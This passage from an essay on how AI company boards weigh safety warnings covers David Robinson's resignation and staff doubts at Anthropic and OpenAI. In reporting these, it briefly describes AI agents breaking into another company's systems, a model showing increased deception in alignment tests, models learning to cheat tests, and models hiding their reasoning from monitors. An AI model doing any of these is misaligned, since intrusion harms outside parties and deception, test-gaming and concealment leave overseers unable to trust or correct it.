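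Toner's account and the review's conclusion could both be right, because directors can stop trusting what they hear about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous. If their main informant has misled them about which checks exist, they can no longer rely confidently on a reassuring estimate from that person, whatever its form, and should have reason to look for another source or a new chief executive. However, the public has only the directors' account and a short summary of the review.

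The reviewers accepted that the directors had the power to do what they did, but the directors still lost their seats. A board that acts on a warning may have to persuade employees and investors as well as a judge.

### David Robinson's resignation

In October 2026 David Robinson, one of OpenAI's advisers, publicly criticised how the company handled risk. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and had helped to draft the Preparedness Framework. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

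Robinson objected to OpenAI's method of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening its safeguards, not to a particular forecast. He argued that this method makes regular failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models improve. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, his examples included a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with slower planning and several layers of protection.

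OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the company as saying "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

Recent evidence supports that reply. On 28 September, days before the essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on alignment tests and showed more deception. Cancelling a release is a real sacrifice for safety. It doesn't fully answer Robinson, though, because a company can stop a model that fails its tests and still be careless about dangers the tests miss.

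The same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Even if that is right, colleagues who don't know the details could become more reluctant to pass on bad news.

OpenAI replied through a spokesperson. Outsiders can't tell whether its directors had read Robinson's reports closely, heard his complaints before he left, or thought less of him afterwards.

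### Staff who doubt their strongest models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debate. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they worried mainly that rewarding models for passing tests during training can teach them to cheat, and that the models increasingly conceal their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

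Two dozen sources are enough to show that the concern is real, but not how common it is. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in September, so even if all the sources had worked there, they would have been less than 0.5% of its staff. But it may be that only a few employees have worked closely with the strongest models, and their opinions should count for more. A board could learn far more than Axios did by having everyone who has tested a model anonymously estimate the probability that its safeguards would fail within a year of release.

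Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

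In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", a system that its staff used heavily but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). If Anthropic's directors heard advice only before a public launch, they might never review a model like that. The company's policy partly addresses this by requiring Risk Reports to cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already assessed.

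Very little is public about how the directors of either company judged these warnings. Amodei and Altman often speak about AI risk, but they run the companies as well as sitting on their boards. No outside director seems to have explained publicly how they weighed a particular estimate, or whether a surprise such as the Hugging Face incident changed their trust in their adviser. Shareholders with credible grounds to suspect wrongdoing can ask a Delaware court for board minutes, which is how shareholders found the gaps in Blue Bell's records. The first detailed account of how a board judged its advisers on AI risk may therefore come from a lawsuit after something has gone wrong.
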